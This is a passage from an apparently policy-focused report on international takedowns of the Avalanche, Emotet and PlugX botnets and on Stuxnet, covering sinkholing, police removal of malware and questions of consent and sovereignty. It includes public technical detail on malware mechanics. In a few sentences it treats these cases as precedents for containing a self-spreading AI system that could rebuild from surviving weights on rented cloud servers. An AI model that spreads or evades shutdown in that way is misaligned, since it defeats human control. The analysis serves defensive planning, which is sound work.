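Official statements disagree about how many countries took part. INTERPOL says 30 and Eurojust 29. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* (2016) cites investigators and prosecutors from "more than 40 countries". Four days later, the department's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation* (2016) changed this to "more than 40 jurisdictions", including India, Singapore, Taiwan and Ukraine. None of the statements explains how the countries were counted, and the larger figures may include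 places that gave only limited help. Shadowserver's figure of 57 jurisdictions for the domain names alone is probably the most useful guide to how many legal systems such an operation has to deal with.

The work was divided as follows.

| Body | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg | Led the investigation and asked other states for help |
| FBI and US Department of Justice | Helped to identify suspects and obtained the American court order |
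| Fraunhofer Institute | Analysed captured data and computed the future domain names |
| Europol | Provided secure communications and forensic analysis, and hosted the command post |
| Eurojust | Clarified national legal requirements and helped with letters of request |
| Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort | Built the sinkholes and coordinated the registries |
| ICANN | Supported the approach to the registries |
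| Registries | Blocked names or redirected them to sinkholes |

### Who knew beforehand

Many people had to know something about the plan. Shadowserver had been "quietly working" on it for 18 months, according to its *Avalanche* (2016), and prosecutors from many countries had attended planning meetings. The plan still seems to have stayed secret, since the alleged leader was at home when the police came for him.

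One reason may be that the operators could not see the preparations. They watched their own servers and Spamhaus's blocklists, so they would have noticed if hosting firms had begun switching off machines or if their domains had begun to fail. The organisers left those steps until the action day. Before then, they exchanged letters, court papers and lists of names, and hosting firms did not need to know anything until they received their notices.

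Before the final coordination meeting, German and American officials met separately at Eurojust with a small group of countries that would not attend it. Eurojust does not explain why they met separately. Neither Eurojust nor Shadowserver says when each registry learned of the plan or how much it was told, so it is hard to compare the operation with the response to Conficker, in which defenders tailored a list to each registry.

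The organisers left Andromeda, a botnet that also used Avalanche, out of the 2016 operation because the FBI and Microsoft were still investigating it. They kept this from the public for another year, and Shadowserver's published list of affected malware did not mention Andromeda. In November 2017, police in Belarus arrested a suspect and the partners moved against Andromeda's domains. Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) reports that the sinkholes recorded about two million infected internet addresses in the first 48 hours. The delay protected the investigation, but it also left the owners of the infected computers exposed for longer, without knowing that the authorities had chosen to wait.

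### Separating malicious names from innocent ones

Blocking every domain on the lists would have taken down legitimate websites because, as with Conficker, some of the generated names already belonged to somebody. One of Avalanche's malware families generated arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees"), and another combined ordinary English words. Nymaim also contained the domain of the car rental company Sixt, which it used to disguise traffic going elsewhere.

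The authorities sorted the names into three groups. The vast majority were unregistered, so the registries blocked their registration. The authorities seized names that appeared to belong to criminals, using court orders or similar procedures, and redirected them to Shadowserver's sinkhole. They left a name alone if its owner appeared to be innocent or if another security organisation was already using it as a sinkhole.

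Only a few thousand names needed individual review, but these were hard to classify. In the 2017 round, prosecutors had to check 2,542 registered names by hand and found that more than half, 1,397, were benign. In 2018, 1,014 of 1,416 were. An owner whose domain is wrongly seized may be offline for a long time while trying to recover it, and Le Pochat and colleagues point to signs that this happened with Avalanche domains. Missing a malicious domain could let a criminal regain control of infected machines.

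Le Pochat and colleagues built a machine-learning model to help with the sorting. It used 36 indirect signs, such as the age of the registration, whether the Internet Archive had saved pages from the site, and whether the owner had given a valid telephone number. The researchers could not look for malicious activity, because the point was to act before any occurred, and they avoided visiting the domains because the owners might notice and change their plans. Age was among the most informative signs, because criminals tend to register a domain shortly before their malware first tries to contact it. Criminals could hide this pattern only by registering domains long in advance, which costs money.

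With people checking the hardest cases, the system was right 97.6% of the time on the 2017 and 2018 data. It reduced manual work in the 2019 round by 76.9%. That round had 5,998 registered names to classify, so the same error rate would mean about 140 wrong decisions, for which someone would still be accountable.

### Keeping the blocks in place

INTERPOL had warned on the first day that the operation would not remove malware from infected computers. Because the malware kept generating new domain names, the organisers had to repeat the blocking each year while many machines remained infected.

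Those running the takedown hoped that two rounds would be enough. In November 2017 they blocked or seized about 840,000 domain names. They changed their minds in August 2018, when Shadowserver bought one .ru domain used by Andromeda's malware and pointed it at a sinkhole. Infected machines tried to connect from more than two million additional IP addresses. Shadowserver had been unable to acquire the domain during the 2017 operation because an earlier action had removed it from sale. It lost the domain for a time that autumn because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia.

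The discovery helped persuade the police to run the operation a third time. The organisers could not obtain court orders in Germany, so they relied on American ones, along with letters of support from the German prosecutor. They reached registries for 78 domain endings and gained control of about 854,000 domain names. According to Shadowserver, the lack of German orders might have been a much bigger problem without the relationships formed in the first two years.

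In 2019 the organisers stopped renewing the blocks one year at a time. They processed almost two million domain names covering the next five years, bringing the total for the four rounds to more than 4.3 million. They could then go back to the courts and registries less often, but they had to judge domains years before the malware would use them.

So many rounds were necessary because many machines stayed infected. The sinkholes recorded about 100,000 IP addresses a day in the first year and 1.3 million in the second, an increase that came from adding Andromeda. At the end of 2018 there were still about 1.6 million, and Shadowserver called the clean-up rate "disappointingly slow". In January 2020, infected machines at more than two million addresses were still trying to contact the network.

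### The alleged leader and the court in Poltava

The arrests depended on national courts, and the most important arrest soon went wrong. On 30 November 2016, Ukrainian police went to the Poltava flat of Hennadiy Kapkanov, the alleged head of Avalanche. According to Krebs on Security (2016), he allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through the front door and tried to escape from his fourth-floor balcony. A Europol official told the Associated Press that the police had arrested "the head of the snake".

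A judge in Poltava released Kapkanov within days, saying that prosecutors had not filed the proper charges. Kyiv Post dates the release to 2 December, while Miller, a correspondent for the broadcaster RFE/RL, puts it in the following week. Ukraine's prosecutor-general threatened to have the judge removed, but by then Kapkanov had disappeared.

The organisers could do little about this from abroad. American court orders replaced German ones when those became unavailable in 2018, but only a Ukrainian court could keep a suspect in custody in Ukraine. The authorities lost their main suspect, but his release did not give him back his network, because the servers were offline and the registries continued to block the names. In December 2018 Shadowserver wrote that criminals still had no access to the malware they had run through Avalanche.

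Ukrainian police found Kapkanov in a rented flat in Kyiv on 25 February 2018, carrying a passport in another name, as RFE/RL's *Ukraine Rearrests Alleged Mastermind Of Global Cybercrime Gang* reports. They believed he had been in Ukraine the whole time. The court that had let him go almost 15 months earlier now ordered 60 days in custody, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Hacker wanted by 30 countries arrested in Ukraine* (2018).

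## Emotet, 2021: police take over the servers and remove the malware

The Avalanche operation left the malware on victims' computers, so the organisers had to keep blocking domain names for years. In January 2021, police in Europe and North America took a more direct approach to Emotet, one of the largest botnets of its time. They took over its servers and used them to send a file to infected computers in many countries, without first asking the owners. Three months later, the file deleted the malware.

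### Access for sale

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators gradually turned it into a service for other criminals. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), an automated system e-mailed Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about Covid-19. If the recipient opened the document and allowed its macros (small programs stored inside it) to run, the macros installed Emotet, which could then spread to other computers on the same network.

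The operators let other criminals install their own malware on these machines for a fee. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the customers included the groups behind Trickbot, which stole banking passwords, and Ryuk, which encrypted victims' files for ransom. A computer with Emotet might therefore carry several kinds of malware by the time anyone noticed. In 2017, Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The FBI's investigation began when the district called its local FBI office.

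The service was cheap to run. Britain's National Crime Agency found that the group had moved $10.5 million through a single virtual currency platform in two years and had spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure in the same period (*NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet*, 2021). A group with that much money could afford to replace its servers.

Emotet's operators had also prepared for losing control servers. They arranged these servers in tiers, so anyone who seized a server in one tier still had to find those behind it. Separate distribution servers, typically websites hacked without their owners' knowledge, supplied the malware to new victims. Dutch police found backup files on some of the servers that would have let the operators resume work fairly quickly, according to an account of the Dutch investigation on Privacy-Web.

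The Trickbot botnet had just recovered quickly from an attempt to disrupt it. In October 2020, Microsoft used trademark law against it, and US Cyber Command, a branch of the American military, attacked it at about the same time. The operators rebuilt it in about four weeks, according to the security company Arete. A fallback that looked up domain names through a blockchain helped them. A blockchain is a database with no central owner, so the police had no registry they could ask to block the names.

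### Two and a half years of preparation

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and prosecutors in Frankfurt opened their investigation in August 2018. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) gives an English account of their statement. The investigators began with servers in Germany and used the data on them to find others elsewhere in Europe. They then obtained more data through requests for mutual legal assistance and uncovered more of the network. The British also worked to uncover it for nearly two years. The Dutch opened a criminal investigation in July 2019. Unusually, Dutch law allows the police to hack into computers in some investigations, and the Dutch police used this power to enter Emotet's network and examine it from inside.

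From early 2020, the main partners were in close contact through Europol and Eurojust. Eurojust lists eight participating countries. The U.S. Department of Justice adds Sweden, which is probably why CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption* counts nine governments.

| Country | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Germany | Began its investigation in 2018, seized 17 servers and asked other states to seize more |
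| Netherlands | Hacked into the network and sent the replacement file from the main servers on its territory |
| United Kingdom | Followed the money and identified further servers |
| United States | Worked with foreign police to identify infected computers, and warned hosting firms and other governments |
| Ukraine | Searched properties, seized servers and identified two suspects |
| Lithuania | Seized servers |
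| France and Canada | Took part, but the joint announcement does not say how |
| Sweden | Assisted, according to the American account |

The German investigation lasted almost two and a half years before the takeover, and the wider group had worked together for about a year. The preparation appears to have stayed secret. The main servers were still in use when the police took them over, and a suspected operator still had working access to the network.

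The police also had fewer people to tell than the defenders in the earlier cases. Dozens of registries had to join the fight against Conficker and Avalanche, but the official accounts of the Emotet operation describe no role for them. Emotet apparently had little need of domain names for its control servers. A sample that Hasherezade and Segura (2021), two researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, analysed after the takeover contacted its server by numerical address. The organisers therefore relied mainly on police and prosecutors, who are used to secrecy, to keep the operation secret.

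### From the seizure to the deletion

On 26 January 2021, the police took control of the network. Two of its three main servers were in the Netherlands. The BKA seized 17 servers in Germany, and the authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request.

Ukrainian police raided a residence and filmed themselves seizing cash, computer equipment and what looked like bars of gold or silver. The raid may also have helped the authorities take over the botnet. BornCity reports that they gained control of Emotet's infrastructure from one of the suspected operators in Ukraine, though it does not explain how. Presumably they obtained his passwords or used his computer. The police could then send the malware an update that it would accept, which Conficker's defenders could not do.

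The police replaced the malware on the servers with their own version. Infected computers already checked these servers for updates, so they downloaded it automatically. The new version replaced the old one and communicated only with police servers, so the operators could no longer reach the machines or install anything on them.

The file was largely Emotet with a few changes. Hasherezade and Segura found that it first checked the date. Before 25 April 2021, it loaded an ordinary Emotet component that contacted a police server, so for three months the police in effect ran a very large botnet that did nothing except contact their server. From 25 April, the file would run a removal routine instead. Early reports gave the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero, which makes April month three. The file could also install itself on a computer that had never had Emotet, so someone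 who opened one of the gang's old documents after the takeover could receive the police version.

The delay probably gave system administrators time to check their machines for other malware, as Hasherezade and Segura suggest. In Germany, the police passed the addresses of infected computers to the Federal Office for Information Security, which notified the internet providers, and they were supposed to inform their customers. Elsewhere the information went through national computer emergency teams. The FBI separately told more than 20 American hosting providers about compromised addresses on their networks, and its staff abroad notified authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds more. The hosting firms' help was useful for the cleanup but not needed for the takeover, so the FBI didn't have to reveal the operation in advance.

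On 25 April, the file removed Emotet. It stopped Emotet's processes, deleted its Windows services and removed the registry entry that started it with the computer, according to BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* (2021). The file did not remove other malware, so a computer that Emotet had opened to Trickbot or Ryuk still needed a thorough cleaning.

The FBI had done much the same to Coreflood ten years earlier, so Europol and Eurojust exaggerated when they called the Emotet takeover "a unique and new approach". But it was the most complete of the takedowns described so far, because police both seized the servers and removed the malware.

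It also depended on Emotet's readiness to accept new code from its control servers, a feature that a spreading AI system might not have.

### How large the operation was

The National Crime Agency reported that the partners took down at least 700 servers. Roman Hüssy, a Swiss researcher, had counted 98 active control servers just before the operation. The British total seems to be higher because it includes servers with other functions. Hüssy's count fell to 20 afterwards, but Krebs on Security pointed out that police might have been running some of those, because the infected machines needed somewhere to fetch the file.

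The U.S. Department of Justice put the number of computers infected at some point between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021 at about 1.6 million, though some had probably been cleaned or replaced by the end of that period. The Dutch figure was more than a million. SecurityWeek reported that roughly a million computers were removing the malware in April, but no independent count of successful removals is available, so it is safer to treat a million as the approximate number of machines the police file was meant to clean.

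### Police code on other people's computers

About 45,000 of the 1.6 million computers, less than 3%, were in the United States. Whichever country's police force is considered responsible for the file, many of the computers it changed were probably in other countries. The official announcements do not mention asking other governments for permission. French police and their partners later did ask for it when they cleaned computers infected with PlugX.

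The authorities defended the operation partly by stressing how little it did. The U.S. Department of Justice stated that the action was limited to information that Emotet's operators had installed and did not extend to the computer owners' own information. The technical analyses support this. The police changed a server on their own territory, and the infected machines fetched the file through an update that the criminals had already programmed, so one could argue that no police officer had entered a computer abroad.

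The BKA justified the quarantine differently, describing it as part of international "criminal procedural measures" in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The BKA said it needed to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and allow their owners to clean them, so it had redirected the malware to a server set up for that purpose.

This explains the redirection better than the deletion, because sending a machine's traffic to a police server produces evidence, while removing the malware may destroy some. The three-month delay reduced this problem in practice but did not provide a legal basis for the deletion. BornCity noted at the time that people were debating whether German law allowed it.

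The first of the two main legal objections comes from computer-misuse law. Section 303a of the German criminal code makes it an offence to delete or alter another person's data unlawfully, and many other countries have similar laws. These laws usually make no exception for good intentions. A police force may have authority to alter computers in its own country, but that authority does not automatically extend to a computer in Brazil. It makes little difference that the computer fetched the file itself, because the police supplied the file to change computers abroad.

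The second objection is that police powers normally end at the border, and a state that wants to search or seize something in another country is expected to ask first. Deleting malware is far from a use of force under international law. It might still violate another state's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether such a violation is unlawful in itself if it involves no force or coercion. The states concerned also had little reason to complain, because the operation removed malware from their citizens' computers at no cost to them.

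I find the sovereignty objection more persuasive as a worry about precedent than as a complaint about Emotet.

A comment on the website of the security company ImmuniWeb warned that hostile states might follow the American and European example and run their own mass "cleaning" operations, which would make it very hard to tell an attack from a clean-up. It also warned that removing the malware could damage a computer with an unusual configuration.

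### How the Americans described their part

The FBI's affidavit specified that "Foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" had replaced the malware, on a server overseas. Hasherezade and Segura link this wording to the legal difficulty of sending code through a botnet, even with good intentions. Tens of thousands of the infected computers were in the United States, where FBI agents would probably have needed a warrant to alter them.

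The affidavit described the foreign agency only as a trusted partner that had replaced files on servers in its own jurisdiction. The news site BleepingComputer identified it as the BKA, but the Dutch police announced that the update was on their central servers. Both may be right if the Germans produced the file and the Dutch distributed it. The German announcement referred to disabling the malware on affected German systems. Each government described a part of the operation that it could defend under its own law, and none explained who had authority over computers in countries that took no part.

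CyberScoop concluded that the FBI's allies are sometimes better placed than the FBI to hack criminals. A government with the technical skill to act alone may therefore still need help from a country that has the servers on its territory or the legal power to enter them.

### Germany proposes an explicit power

In June 2026, the German government sent parliament a bill that would give the BKA clearer powers of this kind. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) would allow the BKA to read, delete or alter data belonging to malware on a computer that was the source of a danger, without the owner's knowledge. The BKA would have to limit itself to such data as far as possible and, where feasible, reverse its changes afterwards.

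The conditions are stricter if the measure would also let the police collect data from a private computer without consent. The danger must then be urgent, such as a threat to many people's computers, and a court must approve. In an emergency a senior BKA official could give the order, but it would lapse after three days unless a court confirmed it. The application must identify the connection or device concerned. This is simple for one server, but it is not obvious how it would work for a million infected machines whose addresses the police learn only after the operation begins.

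The BKA could act, for example, when a serious danger can be averted only by working with other states' authorities or international bodies. This describes the Emotet operation well. The bill would also allow the Federal Office for Information Security to order registries and registrars to change a domain's records, and to order cloud providers and data centres to redirect or block traffic. The government expects the BKA to need 264 more staff.

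The bill would settle much of the argument within Germany but could not settle it abroad. A German law cannot make an act lawful in the country where the computer is, and joint action helps only with the states that take part.

### The return of Emotet

The police had not caught everyone. Ukrainian police announced that they had identified two Ukrainian citizens who kept the infrastructure running, and ASIS International reported that Ukrainian police had arrested two people. Sources told Krebs on Security of several arrests in Europe, but the core group was widely thought to be in Russia. A month after the takeover, Trend Micro predicted that the leaders still at large would find a trusted partner, possibly Trickbot, and start again.

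In November 2021, computers already infected with Trickbot began to install a new version of Emotet. The security company ThreatDown headed its report "TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead". Emotet had for years installed Trickbot on its victims' machines, and the police file was designed to leave other malware alone. Some of the computers that helped to rebuild Emotet may therefore have been its former victims, although nobody seems to have established how many.

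By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines in the new botnet, less than a tenth of the American figure for the old one. The operators had to start with borrowed machines because the police had taken their own. The takedown had kept Emotet out of action for almost ten months, compared with four weeks for Trickbot. This is what one would expect if removing malware keeps a botnet down for longer, though two cases are not enough to prove it.

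The operators still had their skills, their contacts and probably much of their money, which were enough to begin again. A spreading AI system might be able to rebuild without an operator if a single copy survived with its weights and enough computing power.

### Later operations

Operation Endgame, which Europol announced in May 2024, addressed the weakness that had allowed Emotet to return. Police acted simultaneously against several services that install malware for other criminals, including Trickbot, IcedID and Smokeloader, to make it harder for one to rebuild another. Europol reported four arrests, more than 100 servers taken down or disrupted and more than 2,000 domains under police control. Germany also publicly sought eight more suspects, which at least made travel riskier for them.

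The mid-2026 operation against SocGholish and StealC went further than the Emotet takedown. Cleaning the hacked websites closed a route to new victims, and freezing €41 million in cryptocurrency made it harder to pay for new servers. The British had traced $10.5 million in Emotet's case, but the January 2021 announcements did not report freezing it.

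## PlugX, 2023–2025: asking each country for permission to clean its computers

The police who took over Emotet in 2021 cleaned computers in other countries without asking those countries first. Two years later, a French security company called Sekoia gained similar power over a worm based on the spying program PlugX. Sekoia decided to ask first. It offered any government free help with cleaning the computers in its own country, and later published how many had accepted.

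### How Sekoia took over the botnet for $7

PlugX lets its operator control someone else's computer remotely. Hackers linked to the Chinese state have used it since at least 2008. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that in 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda added a component that copied the program onto USB drives so that it could reach computers with no internet connection. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025) alleges that the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version.

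A person who plugged in an infected drive saw only a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking it opened a window showing the usual files but also installed the worm, which checked every 30 seconds for other drives to infect. Because it needed this click to spread, it was a worm only in a loose sense. The worm also copied some of the computer's files into a hidden folder on the drive, presumably so the hackers could collect them when someone plugged the drive into a computer connected to the internet.

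Infected machines checked for commands at a single IP address written into the worm's code. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) drew attention to the control server in March 2023, after Szappanos's company, Sophos, had found outbreaks in places as far apart as Ghana and Papua New Guinea. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that two researchers at Sekoia scanned the address on 21 September and got no answer. The operators had probably abandoned it because the worm had spread to more machines than they could manage. Sekoia paid $7 for a server with that address, and it began to receive about 1,000 requests a second.

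This was partly luck. In the podcast episode *CISA takes a victory lap, PlugX removal*, Guerrero-Saade, Raiu and Naraine discussed how unusual it was to capture a particular IP address without help from the police or a security agency. Raiu, a security researcher, said he had sinkholed thousands of domain names but could not remember when anyone had last done this.

### How many machines were infected

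Sekoia's server discarded requests that lacked the worm's distinctive format and recorded the internet addresses that sent the rest. In six months it logged about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. On any one day it received requests from between 90,000 and 100,000. About 15 countries accounted for over 80% of the addresses in a one-day sample, with Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States among those with the most.

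The worm did not give each infected machine its own identifier, so, as with Conficker, counting IP addresses does not give the number of machines. Over six months, one home computer might appear under dozens of addresses if its provider keeps changing them, so the daily figure is the better guide to the botnet's size. The Paris prosecutor's office nevertheless spoke of several million victims worldwide.

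SecurityWeek reported that the worm was still spreading at an average of 20,000 infections a day. This figure also seems too high if it means newly infected machines. At that rate, the number of addresses seen each day would have doubled within a week, unless old infections were disappearing almost as fast. Many of the 20,000 were probably machines already counted under other addresses. Still, the worm could copy itself onto USB drives without orders, so it could keep spreading after its operators had left.

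### Two ways to remove the worm

Unlike Conficker, PlugX ran commands without requiring its author's signature. It encrypted its traffic with a key in two parts, one stored in the worm and the other supplied by the control server. Sekoia could read the first part in a captured copy and, now that it had the server's address, choose the second. It could therefore send the infected machines any command, and anyone else who had bought the address first could have done the same.

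Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove PlugX. The first used the worm's built-in self-delete command, which the server could trigger by sending the same short response to every infected machine. But this didn't clean infected USB drives, so an owner who used one again could reinfect the computer.

The second method needed six responses to make the worm save a small program on the computer and run it. This program removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time. It also deleted the files the worm had collected for theft and moved the owner's files back to where they belonged. Aimé and Meslay called this "very intrusive", since it rearranged folders on a stranger's drive. Raiu asked who would be responsible if a cleaning program crashed somebody's computer. He thought the built-in command was easier to defend legally because it only triggered something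 the malware could already do.

Neither method could reach computers that were offline or USB drives that were not plugged in. Sekoia concluded that no command sent to the infected workstations could remove the worm completely (quoted in Paganini, 2024, *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*).

### Each state decides for its own networks

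Sekoia could have sent the delete command to every infected machine with hardly more work than sending it to one. But a private company would then have been running commands on computers in some 170 countries without their agreement. Sekoia had legal concerns, so it left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity authorities and computer emergency team, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection".

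Sekoia first sent each interested government its data on infections in that country. The government then returned a list of the networks it was willing to have cleaned. Sekoia asked for networks because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another, for instance by satellite, so location alone could mislead. Sekoia then gave the authorities access to the system for three months. During that time, whenever infected machines contacted the server, it sent the delete command or the cleaning program only to those on listed networks.

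Aimé and Meslay presented the proposal at a conference on 25 April 2024. After a report from Sekoia, the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to the cybercrime unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. Europol passed the offer to partner countries. The cleaning began on 18 July, and within days it had helped about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria, according to The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024).

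By then Sekoia had controlled the address for 301 days. The first 217 passed before the conference, while Sekoia counted infections and developed the removal methods, though it may have spoken to some authorities privately. The remaining 84 days are a better measure of how long the first countries took to act on a public offer.

### How many countries accepted

Sekoia published its results on 26 December 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the number of countries that reached each stage.

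| Stage | Countries | Share of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected addresses seen | more than 170 | 100% |
| Asked for data on infections | 34 | about 20% |
| Showed interest in cleaning | 22 | about 13% |
| Carried out cleaning | 10 | about 6% |

The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number Sekoia had seen on a typical day. That is nearly 11 messages per address, so several machines must have shared an address, or some machines needed cleaning more than once. Reinfection from USB drives is a plausible reason for repeat cleaning, because the campaign mainly used the simpler command, which does not clean the drives. The number of computers that stayed clean is unknown.

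Sekoia was not surprised by the low total. It explained that the countries requesting help were not the most infected ones, and that some had listed only certain networks or even individual addresses for cleaning. Consent was therefore partial even among the countries that took part, and most affected countries did not take part at all.

A government that accepted had to find an official with the authority to approve the cleanup, and perhaps a judge as well. The technology did not cause the delay, since Sekoia took only a week to build the portal where governments chose their networks, and the delete command already existed.

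It is harder to say why the others stayed out. Some may have lacked a law that allowed the cleanup, or staff to handle the request. A government on poor terms with France might not have wanted French police to send even harmless commands to its citizens' computers. Others may never have answered. Asking for the data was easier, since it committed a government to nothing and let it warn the owners itself. Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes another route that did not depend on governments, in which Shadowserver passed Sekoia's findings directly to the operators of affected networks. But the owners then had to clean their computers themselves, which many of Conficker's victims never did.

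### The American removal under a domestic court order

The United States used the same French-held server but relied on its own courts. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (2024) sets out the legal basis, a rule of criminal procedure that allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. Without this rule, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant in every district where it found an infected machine. The US Department of Justice (2021) had already used the rule to seek permission to remove hackers' access programs from Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers in the United States.

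A judge in Pennsylvania issued the first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024, about six weeks after the French began. When an infected machine contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners requested its internet address. If the address was American, they sent the delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or collect their contents. The FBI did not use Sekoia's cleaning program.

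The FBI obtained nine warrants, which covered about 4,258 computers and networks. The last expired on 3 January 2025. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but many were probably the same machines under changing addresses, so comparing the two figures understates how complete the operation was. But the FBI acknowledged in December that many American computers were still infected.

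The owners learned of this only afterwards, from their internet providers. The FBI had asked the court to delay the notices because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. That reason was weak by then, because Sekoia had publicly explained how to remove the worm in April, the Paris prosecutor had announced the cleaning in July, and the hackers no longer controlled the address they would have needed to send changes.

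It is unclear whether the United States is one of the ten countries in Sekoia's figures. It may not be, because Sekoia said the participants were not the most infected countries, and the United States was near the top of the one-day sample. If the American total is separate, the two operations together reached at most about 9,800 addresses, a tenth of what Sekoia saw in a day. If it is included, the other nine countries cleaned fewer than 1,300 between them, assuming the Americans and Sekoia counted in roughly the same way.

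The American court authorised changes only to computers in the United States, so its warrant avoided the main objection to the Emotet operation. The FBI still needed French help because the server was under French control, and the Department of Justice acknowledged that the PlugX operation would not have succeeded without the French police and Sekoia.

Raiu welcomed the arrangement because each police force looked after its own "backyard", whereas people had been uneasy about Dutch police cleaning computers in America. Guerrero-Saade, another security researcher, thought it absurd to work out which country had rights over every infected machine when one command from one address could have removed the malware from all of them. He also pointed out that PlugX was an easy case because it mostly infected ordinary computers, whose location was fairly clear. He said permission would be much harder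 to get if the infected machines were rented cloud servers. A spreading AI system would be most likely to use such servers.

### Whether anyone had reason to hurry

The PlugX campaign offered governments free help removing a well-understood worm, using a command the FBI had tested, but only about one in 17 affected countries carried out the cleaning. This is a discouraging precedent for getting quick permission to act against a spreading AI system. However, the worm was dormant. Its operators had abandoned it, Sekoia controlled the server, and the infected computers seemed to work normally, so an official dealing with a ransomware attack could reasonably leave PlugX for later.

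Aimé and Meslay accepted that the botnet could be considered "dead" but warned that anyone who took over the server, or could intercept traffic to it, could give the machines new orders. Their own $7 purchase had shown how easily that could happen. But it also removed most of the danger for as long as Sekoia kept the address, so their warning was a better reason to clean the machines eventually than to do it that month.

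Dormancy therefore probably explains a good deal, especially why some countries did not even ask for data. The Conficker case supports this, since most registries agreed to help within weeks when they faced a deadline. However, blocking domain names was a much smaller request than letting someone abroad run commands on the computers of a country's citizens.

The reply is less convincing for the dozen countries that showed interest in cleaning but had not done it by December. Their authorities had read the offer and thought it worth pursuing, so indifference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some may have lacked the legal power. Five years after Emotet, the German government still thought its federal police needed clearer authority for this kind of work. In a real emergency, governments would have a stronger reason to agree, and perhaps emergency powers to do so, but less time to test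 a removal command before letting it run.

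## Stuxnet and EternalBlue: when the spreading code came from a state

The police and volunteers in the earlier cases lost time and some secrecy by asking for help, but nobody could blame them for the infections, since they had not made the malware. A frontier state would be in a more awkward position, because the code would have come from a developer in its own territory. The closest precedents are two cases in which the source was a government, or was widely reported to be one. Stuxnet was a worm apparently designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost and someone else used to build WannaCry, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers.

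### What Stuxnet did

Factories and power stations run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves or set the speed of motors. Engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers and checked each one for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming these controllers. If it found Step 7 and a controller with the right configuration, it changed the controller's code and hid the change from anyone who inspected the code. On other computers it did little except try to spread further.

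The changes made sense as an attack on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. D'Ascanio's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2015), a Red Cross teaching case, reproduces an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear programmes. Centrifuges at Natanz normally ran at 1,064 Hz. Stuxnet raised this towards 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, then lowered it towards 2 Hz for 50 minutes. It also switched off the alarms that would have alerted the operators.

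The computers that program such controllers are often not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers designed it to travel on USB sticks and local networks. The worm used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, as well as the one Conficker had exploited. In the main technical account, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Symantec guessed that the work had taken five to ten core developers about six months.

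### From five organisations to 155 countries

Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010, and the worm spread from them to partner organisations.

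Stuxnet's makers had tried to limit its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012. It still spread beyond Iran. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the worm on an Iranian customer's system and reported it on 17 June 2010, according to IT World Canada. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, far fewer than the millions Conficker had infected. Roughly 60% of them were in Iran, but Symantec had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries.

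The figures for individual countries vary by security company. Infopackets' *Iran Confirms Nuclear System Hit By Virus* reports that Symantec found 58.85% of infected machines in Iran over three days in July 2010. Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava* put India first.

| Country | Symantec: share of infected machines, July 2010 | Kaspersky: infections in the first five days of detection | Kaspersky: infections, 20–25 September 2010 |
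|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 58.9% | 3,062 | 765 |
| Indonesia | 18.2% | 5,148 | 3,052 |
| India | 8.3% | 8,565 | 8,179 |
| Azerbaijan | 2.6% | 454 | not in the top five |

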